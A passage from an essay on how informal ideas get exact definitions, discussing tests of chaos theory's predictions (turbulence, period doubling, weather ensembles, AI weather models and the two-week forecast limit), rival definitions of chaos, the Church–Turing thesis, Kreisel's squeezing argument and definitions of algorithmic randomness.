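Here x measures how fast the fluid turns over, y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. The solutions stay within bounds but never repeat. The fluid turns one way for an irregular number of swings, then the other way. So a system can behave irregularly without outside disturbances or many variables. Lorenz also plotted each peak in z against the peak before it. The points fell almost exactly on a single curve with one hump, so he could predict the next peak well from the last.

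David Ruelle, one of the founders of chaos theory, objects in *Early chaos theory* (2014) to crediting Lorenz with the discovery that deterministic systems can be unpredictable. He points out that Henri Poincaré explained this in 1908, using the weather as his example. Poincaré wrote that a tenth of a degree more or less at some point could decide where a cyclone strikes. If the confusion was about sensitive dependence, Poincaré cleared it up half a century before the field existed, so chaos theory must have added something more specific.

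### Predictions that physicists tested

One addition was a new theory of how turbulence begins. In 1944 the physicist Lev Landau had proposed that a fluid driven harder and harder acquires one oscillation after another, each with its own frequency, until there are so many that the flow looks irregular. Ruelle and Floris Takens argued in 1971 that this kind of motion is fragile, because once there are a few frequencies, arbitrarily small changes to the equations can produce a "strange attractor", a bounded set of states on which nearby trajectories separate, as they do in Lorenz's system. Their theorem required four frequencies, and in 1978 they and Sheldon Newhouse reduced the number to three.

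An experimenter can tell the two theories apart by splitting a record of the fluid's velocity into frequencies. If Landau was right, more and more sharp peaks should appear. Under the other theory, a continuous band of frequencies should take over after the first few. In 1975 Jerry Gollub and Harry Swinney put water between two cylinders, one inside the other, and rotated the inner one. They measured the velocity at a point by scattering laser light from the fluid. As they raised the speed, they saw three transitions, each adding a frequency. Then, at a well-defined higher speed, all the sharp peaks vanished.

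Gollub and Swinney concluded that Landau's picture was wrong for this flow, but said only that their results were perhaps consistent with Ruelle and Takens. They were right to be cautious, because Ruelle and Takens's theorem shows that chaotic motion is possible close to motion with a few frequencies, but doesn't show how common it is. Other experiments also found fluids that become turbulent by different routes.

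Chaos theory's most exact prediction comes from one of those routes. If we replace the 4 in the map with an adjustable number r, x settles to a single value when r is between 1 and 3. It begins to cycle through two values at r = 3, four at about 3.449, eight at about 3.544 and sixteen at about 3.564. The intervals between these doublings are about 0.449, 0.095 and 0.020, so each is between four and five times as long as the next. The doublings converge at about r = 3.570, where chaos begins, and the ratio of each interval to the next approaches 4.669.

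In 1975 Mitchell Feigenbaum found that a map built from a sine curve has the same limiting ratio. He then explained why any map with one smooth hump and an ordinary rounded top should have it. Taking every second step of such a map and magnifying the middle of its graph gives a hump much like the original. Repeating this turns all such maps into the same shape, and the ratio depends only on that shape. An experimenter can therefore make a prediction about a heated fluid without knowing its equations. If the fluid's oscillation keeps doubling its period as the heating increases, the intervals between doublings should shrink by a factor of about 4.669 each time.

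Albert Libchaber and Jean Maurer tested the idea in Paris at the end of the 1970s. They heated liquid helium from below in a cell a few millimetres wide, which left room for only a couple of convection rolls, and recorded the temperature. The oscillation doubled its period several times before it became irregular. In 1982 Libchaber and two other colleagues repeated the experiment with mercury in a magnetic field, which steadied the rolls. They saw four doublings and measured the ratio as 4.4, with an uncertainty of 0.1. This is somewhat low, but 4.669 is the limit after infinitely many doublings, and noise hides all but the first few. The agreement is still impressive because 4.669 came from iterating simple formulas, without any data about fluids.

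Ruelle gives Jacques Laskar's work on the solar system as an example of chaos theory at its best. Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in 100 million years. Geologists who date sediments by cycles in the Earth's orbit can therefore rely on calculated orbits for only tens of millions of years.

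Much of chaos theory therefore does make predictions. They concern the order in which kinds of behaviour appear, the ratios between the points at which they appear, and how long other predictions will hold. They rarely concern the exact state of a system at a given time.

### Did anyone use it?

In *Quick look*, Van Nostrand and Altair addressed the separate question of whether chaos theory was useful outside the laboratory. They made only quick checks and did not work out how far each application depended on the mathematics.

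Altair's verdict on cryptography was a strong no. He found no serious use of chaos theory in the field, although a good cipher has something like sensitive dependence, since a tiny change in the message produces a completely different output. Van Nostrand's verdict was also no for approximate entropy, a measure of how regular a series of measurements is. Its inventors meant it for medical data such as the heartbeats of unborn babies and brain waves under anaesthesia, but she found that doctors use simpler methods for the heartbeats and that the anaesthesia monitors on sale use other measures.

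She accepted fractals, shapes that show new detail at every magnification, because they led to antennas now common in mobile phones. She also credited Benoit Mandelbrot's early work on errors in telephone lines, which showed that stronger signals would not remove the errors and that phone companies needed redundancy. These examples are weaker evidence for chaos theory than the verdict suggests. Strange attractors are usually fractals, but an engineer can design a fractal antenna without knowing anything about sensitive dependence.

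Van Nostrand interviewed two ecologists, Stephen Munch and Tanya Rogers, who work on empirical dynamical modelling, a way of forecasting from incomplete data. She judged the method to be unproven. For example, the number of fish in a bay may depend on their prey, which nobody has counted. Past prey affected past numbers of fish, so fish counts from several earlier years can stand in for the missing data. By Takens's theorem, if the states that the system visits in the long run form a shape with five dimensions, eleven counts are enough, which is twice the dimension plus one.

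Munch said that the method usually improves the accuracy of predictions by 20 to 50 per cent. In simulations it also increased sustainable harvests by 10 to 50 per cent, but he could not yet say whether real harvests would improve, and according to *Quick look* the results of his experiment with wild shrimp are not due until 2041. A salmon model by Rogers is already in use and seems to predict better than the old one, but it doesn't count as a success for chaos theory, because there were only about twenty years of data, too few to use the time lags. Still, the shrimp and squid forecasts show that finding chaos doesn't always mean giving up on prediction. Managers had blamed the swings in these populations on unpredictable changes in the environment, but a deterministic model predicted part of them a short time ahead.

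Weather forecasting was the clearest case of chaos theory contributing to prediction. Altair, following a 2004 history by the meteorologist John Lewis, describes how early computer forecasters hoped to predict the weather by putting the best available measurements into the best available model. After about a decade, some of them suggested running several forecasts from slightly different starting points, so that a storm missed by the main forecast might show up in another. Lorenz argued for taking unpredictability seriously, and in 1969 Edward Epstein proposed forecasting a distribution of possible weather.

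Calculating such a distribution directly is infeasible, since the variances and covariances alone number about 500 billion for a model with a million variables. The alternative is to pick a sample of starting states and run the model from each, but fifty runs take fifty times as much computing as one. Forecasters therefore kept to a single best guess for about two decades while computers became cheaper, and the major national services switched to multiple runs in the early 1990s. Anyone can test the resulting forecasts by checking whether it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which they give a 30 per cent chance of rain.

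Altair questioned how much of this depended on the mathematics of chaos. "It's not like current weather modeling software is importing a library called chaos.cpp", he wrote. He could imagine forecasters arriving at the same methods just by realising early that the weather is complicated. Van Nostrand suspected that chaos theory had helped justify projects whose funders would otherwise have demanded an impossible degree of predictability.

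Their doubt has some historical support, since people had proposed multiple forecasts before Lorenz's 1963 paper. But knowing that weather is unpredictable isn't enough to choose fifty starting states from the countless possible ones. One of the techniques Altair mentions, singular vectors, uses the mathematics of error growth to find the small changes that will grow fastest over a set period. That mathematics is older than the name "chaos theory", so it is hard to say which field should get the credit.

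### Can anyone test a limit on prediction?

A single sufficiently good forecast would refute a claim that nobody can predict something, even though every failed forecast is consistent with it. The best-known claim of this sort is that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead.

The formula for the horizon does not imply any such limit. As long as λ is fixed, better measurements always extend the horizon, even if a small extension requires much better measurements. Lorenz gave a stronger argument in 1969. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. Suppose the time errors take to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large shrinks to about 0.63 of its value each time the size is halved, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. The total time errors take to spread up from ever smaller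 eddies is then proportional to 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 and so on, which stays below about 2.7. Measuring smaller and smaller eddies would therefore gain less and less time, and even nearly perfect measurements would leave a finite horizon. Meteorologists sometimes call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the steady exponential growth in Lorenz's three equations.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a different source, a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later models gave limits of 15 to 17 days in middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

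Lorenz's argument also has testable consequences. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran a detailed physics-based model from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The variance between the resulting winds grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, especially where it rained. After two days, the variance was doubling only once a day. Selz and other colleagues had earlier estimated that this effect will dominate only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, so today's forecasts fail mainly for other reasons.

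AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather, gave researchers a new way to test the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used one called GraphCast to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent every time. In 61 cases they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. These forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, and some skill was detectable until day 33. They argued that no starting state should do so well if small eddies imposed a two-week limit. They thought it more likely that errors in small eddies have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

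This does not follow, as the angle-doubling rule shows. Suppose each step doubles the angle and then adds a random nudge of at most a millionth. The nudges double too, so nobody can predict the angle much more than twenty steps ahead, even from a perfectly known start. But once the record is complete, we can add half of the first nudge to the starting angle, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third and so on. From this new start, doubling without nudges stays within a millionth of the record at every step. Such a start always exists, but nobody could have found it beforehand, because it depends on later nudges. Small eddies may nudge the large-scale weather in the same way. Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find their starting states, and acknowledge that nobody knows whether one can find such states in real time.

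There is also evidence that the adjustments partly made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used 36 starting times in 2017. They also tried leaving the starting state alone and making small changes to GraphCast, fitted to each case. This reduced errors over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. Making a separate change for each day of the forecast reduced them by 87 per cent.

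They then accepted an adjustment to the starting state only if it helped both models. GraphCast's improvement from adjusting the starting state alone dropped from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21. They now say they are less certain how to interpret the 30-day result, because they cannot separate genuine correction from overfitting.

AI models are in any case doubtful evidence on this question. Selz and Craig found that none of the six they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth of errors. In others the growth came from numerical noise, and in two of them it disappeared when the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models designed to produce a range of forecasts also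 reproduce the rapid growth of small errors poorly. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones smooth away noise added to their inputs.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They experimented with another of Lorenz's simplified systems, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. An AI model that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, showed no butterfly effect. Its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate than those of a model that had learned from everything, which did show something like the butterfly effect. Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps show the same trade-off. The version with a 24-hour step gives useful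 forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect, while the version with a one-hour step gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days and has something close to the effect.

An AI model may thus forecast well partly because its training data left out the small, fast motions. If so, its forecasts can't show whether those motions limit the predictability of the real atmosphere. The evidence on the other side is also indirect, since most of it comes from physics-based simulations, which have their own faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that an AI model that disagrees with a simulation is not necessarily wrong.

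How far ahead one can predict also depends on what one is predicting. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* argues that the two-week limit applies only to the complete state of the atmosphere, and that its slowly changing components can be predicted for longer. The proof sketch does not allow for errors that spread from the fast components to the slow ones, which was Lorenz's central point in 1969. Still, the conclusion has practical support. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slow components, and on several measures it did better than the leading European physics-based system five to six weeks ahead. But predicting that a fortnight next month will be wetter than usual does not contradict a limit on forecasting the weather of particular days.

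People can therefore test the two-week claim once they specify what they are forecasting, how accurately they can measure the initial conditions and how much skill the forecast must have. A method that forecast daily weather a month ahead, using only what was known at the time, would refute the claim, but none of these studies provides one.

### Rival definitions of chaos

Feigenbaum and the experimenters worked without an agreed definition of chaos, and several definitions are still in use. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced the word in their 1975 paper *Period Three Implies Chaos*. They proved that if a continuous map sends an interval into itself, as 4x(1 − x) does, and has a cycle of three values, then it has cycles of every other length too. It also has an uncountable set of special starting points. The sequences from any two of these points come arbitrarily close together again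 and again, but always separate afterwards.

Robert Devaney's 1986 textbook sets three conditions for chaos. The system must be able to get from near any state to near any other, it must have cycles arbitrarily close to every state, and it must show sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In 1992 five mathematicians proved that the third condition follows from the other two, so the property most people associate with chaos is redundant in the definition. Physicists usually check instead whether the motion stays within bounds and has a positive Lyapunov exponent, which they can estimate from data.

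These definitions disagree even about simple systems. When r is 3.83, Feigenbaum's map has a cycle of three values, so it is chaotic according to Li and Yorke. But almost every starting value leads to that cycle. Small errors die out, the Lyapunov exponent is negative, and anyone who runs the map on a computer sees the same three numbers repeating. The definitions also disagree about a system that combines 4x(1 − x) with a clock hand that moves by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. Errors in x still double, so the Lyapunov exponent is positive. But the hand never returns to an earlier position, so the combined system has no cycles and fails Devaney's test.

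In 2009 the philosopher Charlotte Werndl asked what chaos had taught us about unpredictability that was new. Poincaré had already described how small errors grow, in his cyclone example, and they also grow in systems that aren't chaotic. For example, if we keep doubling a number, any error in it doubles too. But the first measurement always stays informative, because the larger of two starting numbers always leads to the larger result.

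Werndl's answer was that in a chaotic system, information about the distant past becomes almost irrelevant to the probability of any present event. Suppose we know x was within a millionth of 0.3 thirty steps ago and want to know whether it is above one half now. Thirty doublings have spread that small range of angles over hundreds of half-turns, so even with the old measurement, the odds are close to fifty-fifty. Mathematicians call this property mixing, and Werndl proposed using it to define chaos.

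Her definition excludes the map with the clock hand, because anyone who knows where the hand was long ago can work out where it is now. Someone who thinks of chaos as the growth of small errors will want to include it. A proof cannot settle whether the definition should include the map, just as it could not settle the choice between rival notions of infinite size.

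## Test whether a definition captures the idea it was meant for: computability

People can still argue about such choices in an orderly way. Rudolf Carnap called replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one "explication". He advised first making the old concept "as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples" (quoted in De Benedetto 2023), and in 1950 he listed four criteria for the new one. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the same purposes. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use, and fruitful, so that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. It should also be simple, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity matters only between candidates that do equally well on the other three criteria.

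Carnap's own example was "fish". People used to count whales as fish, because they meant roughly any animal that lives in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept, limited to cold-blooded animals with backbones that have gills all their lives, because these animals have far more in common than all the animals that live in water. The zoologists gave up some similarity to the old concept in return for fruitfulness. Carnap thought it made sense to ask whether such a replacement is satisfactory, but not whether it is true.

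Computability is the best case against Carnap on this point. Kurt Gödel said Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure was "both correct and unique". If he was right, people can discover the correct definition of an informal idea without experiments. But Gödel had earlier refused to accept two other definitions that turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. His reasons show what kind of evidence can support the claim that a definition is correct.

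### Why logicians needed a definition

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the decision problem as the main problem of mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that they wanted a finite procedure for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", and a valid formula is true however we interpret its other words. For example, "if there is someone whom everybody loves, then everybody loves someone" is valid. The converse is not, because everybody might love only themselves.

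Hilbert and Ackermann expected that such a procedure existed. If they had found one, they could have published it, and readers could have seen that it worked by rote. Proving that no procedure exists is harder, because the proof has to cover procedures nobody has thought of. Logicians who wanted to prove this had to be able to say whether any proposed method counted as systematic. Turing later compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand in ordinary use but find hard to apply to tomatoes, coal or viruses.

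They needed an exact definition of an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) requires that a person be able to follow the rules step by step, that the instructions and the steps be finite in number, and that the person need no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. The vague part is the requirement that no ingenuity be needed.

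An early candidate for an exact definition of computability was the class of primitive recursive functions. These are built from very simple functions, mainly by rules that give the value at n + 1 in terms of the value at n. Addition is repeated counting, multiplication is repeated addition and taking powers is repeated multiplication, so all three belong to the class. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that uses higher and higher operations in this sequence as its input grows. Anyone can calculate it by following the rules, given enough time and paper, but it eventually grows faster than every function in the class, so the definition was too narrow.

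A more general argument seemed to show that any definition would be incomplete. Suppose we list all the functions that fit a definition as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, with instructions for calculating each. We can then calculate a new function g by finding the nth function's value at n and adding one, so that g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Since g differs from each fₙ at n, it isn't on the list, and the definition has left out a function we can calculate.

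### Gödel's refusal

Around March 1934, the Princeton logician Alonzo Church proposed to Gödel that the effectively calculable functions are those definable in his lambda calculus, a notation in which calculating means repeatedly substituting one expression into another. Church's student Stephen Kleene had shown that a wide variety of ordinary functions could be defined this way. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Soare reports in *Computability and Recursion*. Gödel's only suggestion was to write down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and see what followed from them.

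That year Gödel described another class, the general recursive functions, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand. Each of these functions is defined by a set of equations from which one can derive its values by substitution. Church adopted this class in place of his own and announced to the American Mathematical Society on 19 April 1935 that the class contained exactly the effectively calculable functions. Church and Kleene also proved that the general recursive functions are the same as those definable in the lambda calculus.

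Gödel had invented one of the two definitions, and Kleene's proofs relied on Gödel's technique of coding formulas as numbers. Yet according to Soare, he remained unconvinced of Church's thesis through the publication of Church's paper in 1936. Soare refers readers to Martin Davis's *Why Gödel Didn't Have Church's Thesis* (1982) for the reasons. Gödel wrote much later that in 1934 he had been "not at all convinced" that his own definition covered every possible kind of recursion. In 1981, Kleene cautiously suggested that Gödel accepted the thesis only after Turing's paper appeared. Gödel's own remarks fit this, since he always credited Turing with the definition of computability.

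Church had another argument besides the equivalence. A calculation proceeds in steps, and if each step is recursive, so is the whole calculation. The theorem behind this is sound, but Church gave no good reason to think each step must be recursive. The historian Wilfried Sieg calls this the stumbling block in Church's argument, and Turing's former student Robin Gandy found the same gap. Someone who doubted that all effective calculations are recursive could have the same doubt about a single step.

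### Turing's clerk

Turing closed the gap by asking what a person calculating can do in one step. He imagined someone writing symbols on squared paper and ignored inessentials such as eating and sleeping. The person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, because among infinitely many some would look almost identical. They can take in only a limited number of squares at once, which is why nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Any new squares they look at lie within a fixed distance of the previous ones.

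Turing also assumed that the person has only finitely many relevant states of mind. The current state and the symbols in view determine the person's next step. In each step, the person may change one symbol in view, look at different squares or enter a new state of mind. Complicated operations consist of many such small steps.

A machine with the same limits can do the same work. Turing replaced the sheet of paper with a tape divided into squares, and the states of mind with finitely many internal settings. He first let the machine read and move several squares at a time, as the person can. He then argued that a simpler machine, which reads one square and moves one square at a time, can get the same result in more steps.

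A machine of this simpler kind can add one to a binary number with only one working setting, which corresponds to the thought "carry one". It starts at the last digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It therefore turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

Each machine is a finite table of instructions, so we can list them all. The argument against earlier definitions fails here because some machines never stop. If the nth machine runs forever when given n, it has no result to add 1 to. We could avoid this problem if some machine could determine whether the nth machine stops when given n. Another machine could then calculate a function that adds 1 to the nth machine's result if it stops, and gives 0 if it doesn't. But this function would differ from the function of every machine on the list, including the one that calculates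 it, which is impossible. So no machine can determine in every case whether a machine stops.

Davis stated the result in this form in the 1950s. Turing had used a similar argument to show that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it ever prints a particular symbol. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula that is provable in first-order logic exactly when the machine prints that symbol. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore also decide which machines print the symbol, so no such machine exists. Gödel had proved in 1930 that the provable formulas are the valid ones, so no machine can solve Hilbert's problem.

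The conclusion that no person could solve Hilbert's problem by an effective method either rests on the claim now known as the Church–Turing thesis. Boker and Dershowitz (2022) state the thesis in both directions: a Turing machine can obtain the result of every effective calculation, and every result it obtains comes from an effective calculation. The conclusion depends on the first direction, because if Turing had overlooked some kind of effective method, that method might have solved the problem.

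### Correcting the simpler story

The two main rivals to Turing's definition were proved equivalent to each other before his paper appeared. Turing heard of Church's proposal while preparing the paper for publication and added a proof that his own definition was equivalent to it, so readers saw his analysis and the equivalence together. In Alex and Elizabeth's dialogue, Altair instead recalled that mathematicians first read Turing and found him compelling, and that people proved the other definitions equivalent or narrower over the next few years.

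Altair was right about what persuaded people, though, at least in Gödel's case. Two equivalent definitions had not convinced Gödel, but Turing's account of what a person does when calculating convinced him. Church himself wrote in 1937 that Turing's version made the connection with the ordinary idea immediately evident. But Emil Post, who independently arrived at nearly the same analysis in 1936, insisted that the thesis was a working hypothesis and complained that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

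Turing set out to solve Hilbert's decision problem, although Altair's *Agent foundations* also describes him as trying to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers". He came to the subject in the spring of 1935, when he heard Max Newman lecture in Cambridge on Gödel's work and the decision problem, and he handed Newman his solution on 15 April 1936. At that time a "computer" was usually a person employed to calculate, and Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, stress that the original thesis was about calculations by people. Turing's paper did describe a universal machine, which can imitate any other by reading a description of it, and this idea later influenced the design of electronic computers.

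This weakens the comparison with agent foundations. Other people had already stated the problem, so anyone could check whether a definition of effective method was exact enough to use in solving it. Someone looking for the right definition of "agent" may have no agreed problem to check it against.

### What clear cases and coincidences can show

The most basic test is to check the definition against cases nobody disputes. Primitive recursion failed this test because it excludes Ackermann's function, which can be calculated by rote. Turing showed that his machines could calculate the digits of π, e, and every real root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. Since then, every function that people have found a way to calculate by rote has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

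A clear counterexample can refute a definition, but no number of successes rules out a later failure. Gandy remarked that some genius might one day introduce "an entirely new sort of calculation". Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich pointed out in 2008 that Newtonian mechanics had lasted much longer than the seventy years since Church's proposal before physicists found it inadequate. There is hardly any doubt about the converse, that whatever a Turing machine computes is computable in the informal sense, because a person can always follow the machine's table by rote. Elliott Mendelson thought this argument was as clear a proof as any he had seen in mathematics, even though it involves an informal idea.

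One test is whether definitions that look different turn out to be equivalent, but this did not convince Gödel. Many equivalent definitions of computability are now known, including ones based on Post's systems for rewriting strings of symbols and on machines that store numbers in registers. People often cite their agreement as strong evidence that they capture the intended idea, but the logician Georg Kreisel asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Several people can make the same mistake, especially if they share a background. Church and Kleene worked together in Princeton, where Gödel had presented his definition in lectures.

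Agreement among definitions also doesn't show which informal idea they define. In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell cited it as evidence about machines in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fallacy, since the definitions were meant for human calculation, and gives the example of an imaginary accelerating machine. Suppose a machine takes one second for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. It completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could write 0 and then simulate a given Turing machine, changing the 0 to 1 if that machine ever stops. After two seconds, the digit would show whether the simulated machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can determine in every case. Perhaps nobody could build such a device, but the definitions don't cover every machine we can describe.

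Equivalence does show that a concept doesn't depend on arbitrary details of notation. Gödel came to regard this as very important. In 1946 he said that computability had an absolute definition, one that doesn't depend on the choice of formal language, whereas logicians could define provability and definability only relative to a particular language.

### What limits and axioms can show

Turing's argument derives the definition from limits on a calculating person. Anyone who accepts the limits has to accept the conclusion. This makes disagreement easier to deal with, because a doubter has to say which limit is wrong or what Turing left out.

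Gandy thought Turing was too quick to replace paper with tape, because symbols that are close together on a page may end up far apart on a tape. In 1972 Gödel raised a more fundamental objection, that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Turing had already offered a way to avoid talking about the mind. At each step, the person computing could follow a written note that says what to do and how to write the next note. They could then take a break after any step, or hand the job to someone else, without losing anything.

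This works as long as each note belongs to the same fixed procedure, but Gödel was thinking of a mind that could come to understand new concepts. *Gödel and Turing's thesis* (2008) explains that he came to distinguish finite procedures from mechanical ones and argued that some finite procedures might not be mechanical. He still accepted Turing's account of the mechanical ones, so his objection leaves the definition intact as an account of calculation by rote. But it challenges the claim that Turing's limits apply to all mathematical thought.

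Several logicians have tried to turn the derivation into a proof from axioms, much as Gödel had suggested to Church. In 1980 Gandy gave axioms for machines, including those with many parts working at once, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them. Sieg gave four axioms for human calculation. Dershowitz and Gurevich described calculations as sequences of states governed by three general conditions, and added a fourth that allows only undeniably computable operations at the start. They proved that every numerical function calculated this way from basic arithmetic is recursive.

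Such a theorem cannot show that its axioms describe effective calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who accepts the proof must also accept that the axioms are a satisfactory account of the informal idea, and this second thesis is no more proved than the first. The philosopher Saul Kripke faced the same difficulty in 2013 when he argued that a calculation is a deduction from its instructions. His argument requires that we can express every such deduction in first-order logic, and most of the remaining doubt concerns this assumption. If it holds, Gödel's theorem of 1930 guarantees a formal proof of each result, and a Turing machine can find the proof by working through all possible ones.

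The axioms are still useful because it is easier to judge whether somebody can read unlimited symbols at a glance than whether every effectively calculable function is recursive. Turing did not think anyone could prove the thesis outright. In 1954 he wrote of a closely related claim that "Propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because its status lay somewhere between a theorem and a definition.

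### Kreisel's squeeze

For logical validity, a proof comes closer to showing that an exact definition fits an informal idea. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the argument to a 1967 paper by Kreisel. Logicians define validity using structures. A structure is a collection of things together with an interpretation of the non-logical words; for example, it could be a group of people and a list of who loves whom. A formula is valid in the technical sense if it is true in every structure whose members form a set.

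Informally, a valid formula should be true in every structure, which might be a stronger requirement. The collection of all sets is too large to be a set itself. A formula could conceivably be true in every structure that is a set, yet false when interpreted over the collection of all sets. It would then meet the technical definition of validity without being valid in the informal sense.

Kreisel excluded this possibility in three steps. First, every formula that we can prove in first-order logic is informally valid, because the axioms are plainly true under any interpretation and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Second, every informally valid formula is true in all the structures that are sets, because an exception would be a counterexample. Third, Gödel's theorem of 1930 says that every formula true in all those structures is provable. Writing A ⊆ B for "everything in A is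 also in B", we have

provable ⊆ informally valid ⊆ true in every set structure ⊆ provable.

The informal idea lies between two exact ones, and a theorem shows that those two cover the same formulas, so all three groups of formulas are the same. Anyone who accepts the first two steps can reach this conclusion without defining the informal idea exactly.

The argument shows only that the informal idea and the exact ones apply to the same formulas, not that they have the same meaning. Similarly, "equilateral" and "equiangular" apply to the same triangles but have different meanings. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, argue that such arguments do not single out one informal notion of validity. This is plausible, since any notion that satisfies the first two steps will apply to those same formulas.

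Some people would instead call an inference valid if its premises could not possibly be true while its conclusion was false. By that standard, "this is water, so it contains hydrogen" may be valid, because nothing without hydrogen could be water. But the sentence becomes false if we interpret "hydrogen" as meaning gold, so Kreisel's second step fails for this notion. His argument works only after we have decided that validity should not depend on what the non-logical words mean, and that decision is already part of explication.

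The argument also needs a theorem to close the gap. Second-order logic, which lets one talk about all properties of things as well as the things themselves, has no complete system of proof, so Kreisel's third step is not available there. *the squeezing argument in frege* (2015), a post on Riki Heck's blog, lists at least three arguments of this type. They concern validity, computability and Gottlob Frege's definition of being reachable by repeating a relation, as one reaches an ancestor by going repeatedly from child to parent.

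Peter Smith argues in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) that Church's thesis can be proved informally, though he admits that few people agree. His lower bound is the class of functions that Turing machines compute. For an upper bound, he uses a much more permissive kind of calculation, devised by Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky in the 1950s. It uses a network of linked cells instead of a tape and allows a limited patch of the network to be rebuilt at each step, but it still computes only the functions that Turing machines compute.

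Smith's upper bound largely answers Gandy's worry about two-dimensional paper, since a network can have almost any layout. But the argument still assumes that every effective method works on one limited patch at a time. Gödel, who held that the mind keeps developing, could have rejected this premise as he rejected Turing's. The argument is more useful for showing how much Turing could have relaxed his assumptions without changing the result.

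### Randomness, where no definition won

The anonymous critic who commented on Altair's *Agent foundations* also suggested that computation might be "sort of a one-off" in how well it can be formally defined. Gödel's 1946 remark gives this suggestion some support, since he could not say the same of provability or definability. The example of randomness gives it more support.

Suppose we toss a coin forever and write down the results. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails does not look random, but we can't use its probability to explain why, because every individual infinite sequence has probability zero. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that in a random sequence, heads make up half of the results in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in any subsequence that a gambler picks out by a rule. Critics replied that no sequence is random by this definition, because for any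 sequence with infinitely many heads, some rule happens to pick out exactly the heads.

In 1940 Church answered them by allowing only rules that someone could compute. Most sequences then satisfy von Mises's condition, because there are far more sequences than computable rules. But Jean Ville had already shown how to construct, for any such list of rules, a sequence that satisfies the condition although heads never fall behind tails. A fair coin has zero probability of producing such a sequence, so this definition too got a clear case wrong.

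In 1966, Per Martin-Löf proposed more broadly that a random sequence must pass every computable test for suspicious patterns. Each test is a series of ever narrower groups of sequences, where fair coin flips have at most a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing a sequence in the nth group. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every group. For example, if the nth group contains the sequences that begin with n heads, only the sequence of all heads fails. Ville's sequence fails at least one such test, so it doesn't count as random.

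Claus-Peter Schnorr objected that some of these tests are not effective enough, because one can list the sequences in each group bit by bit and know that their probability stays below the limit, yet be unable to calculate that probability. He allowed only tests for which one can calculate it. This leaves fewer tests to pass, so more sequences count as random. A third definition, computable randomness, requires that no computable betting strategy can win unlimited money at fair odds. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds. Franklin and Porter trace the history of these definitions and their successors in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020).

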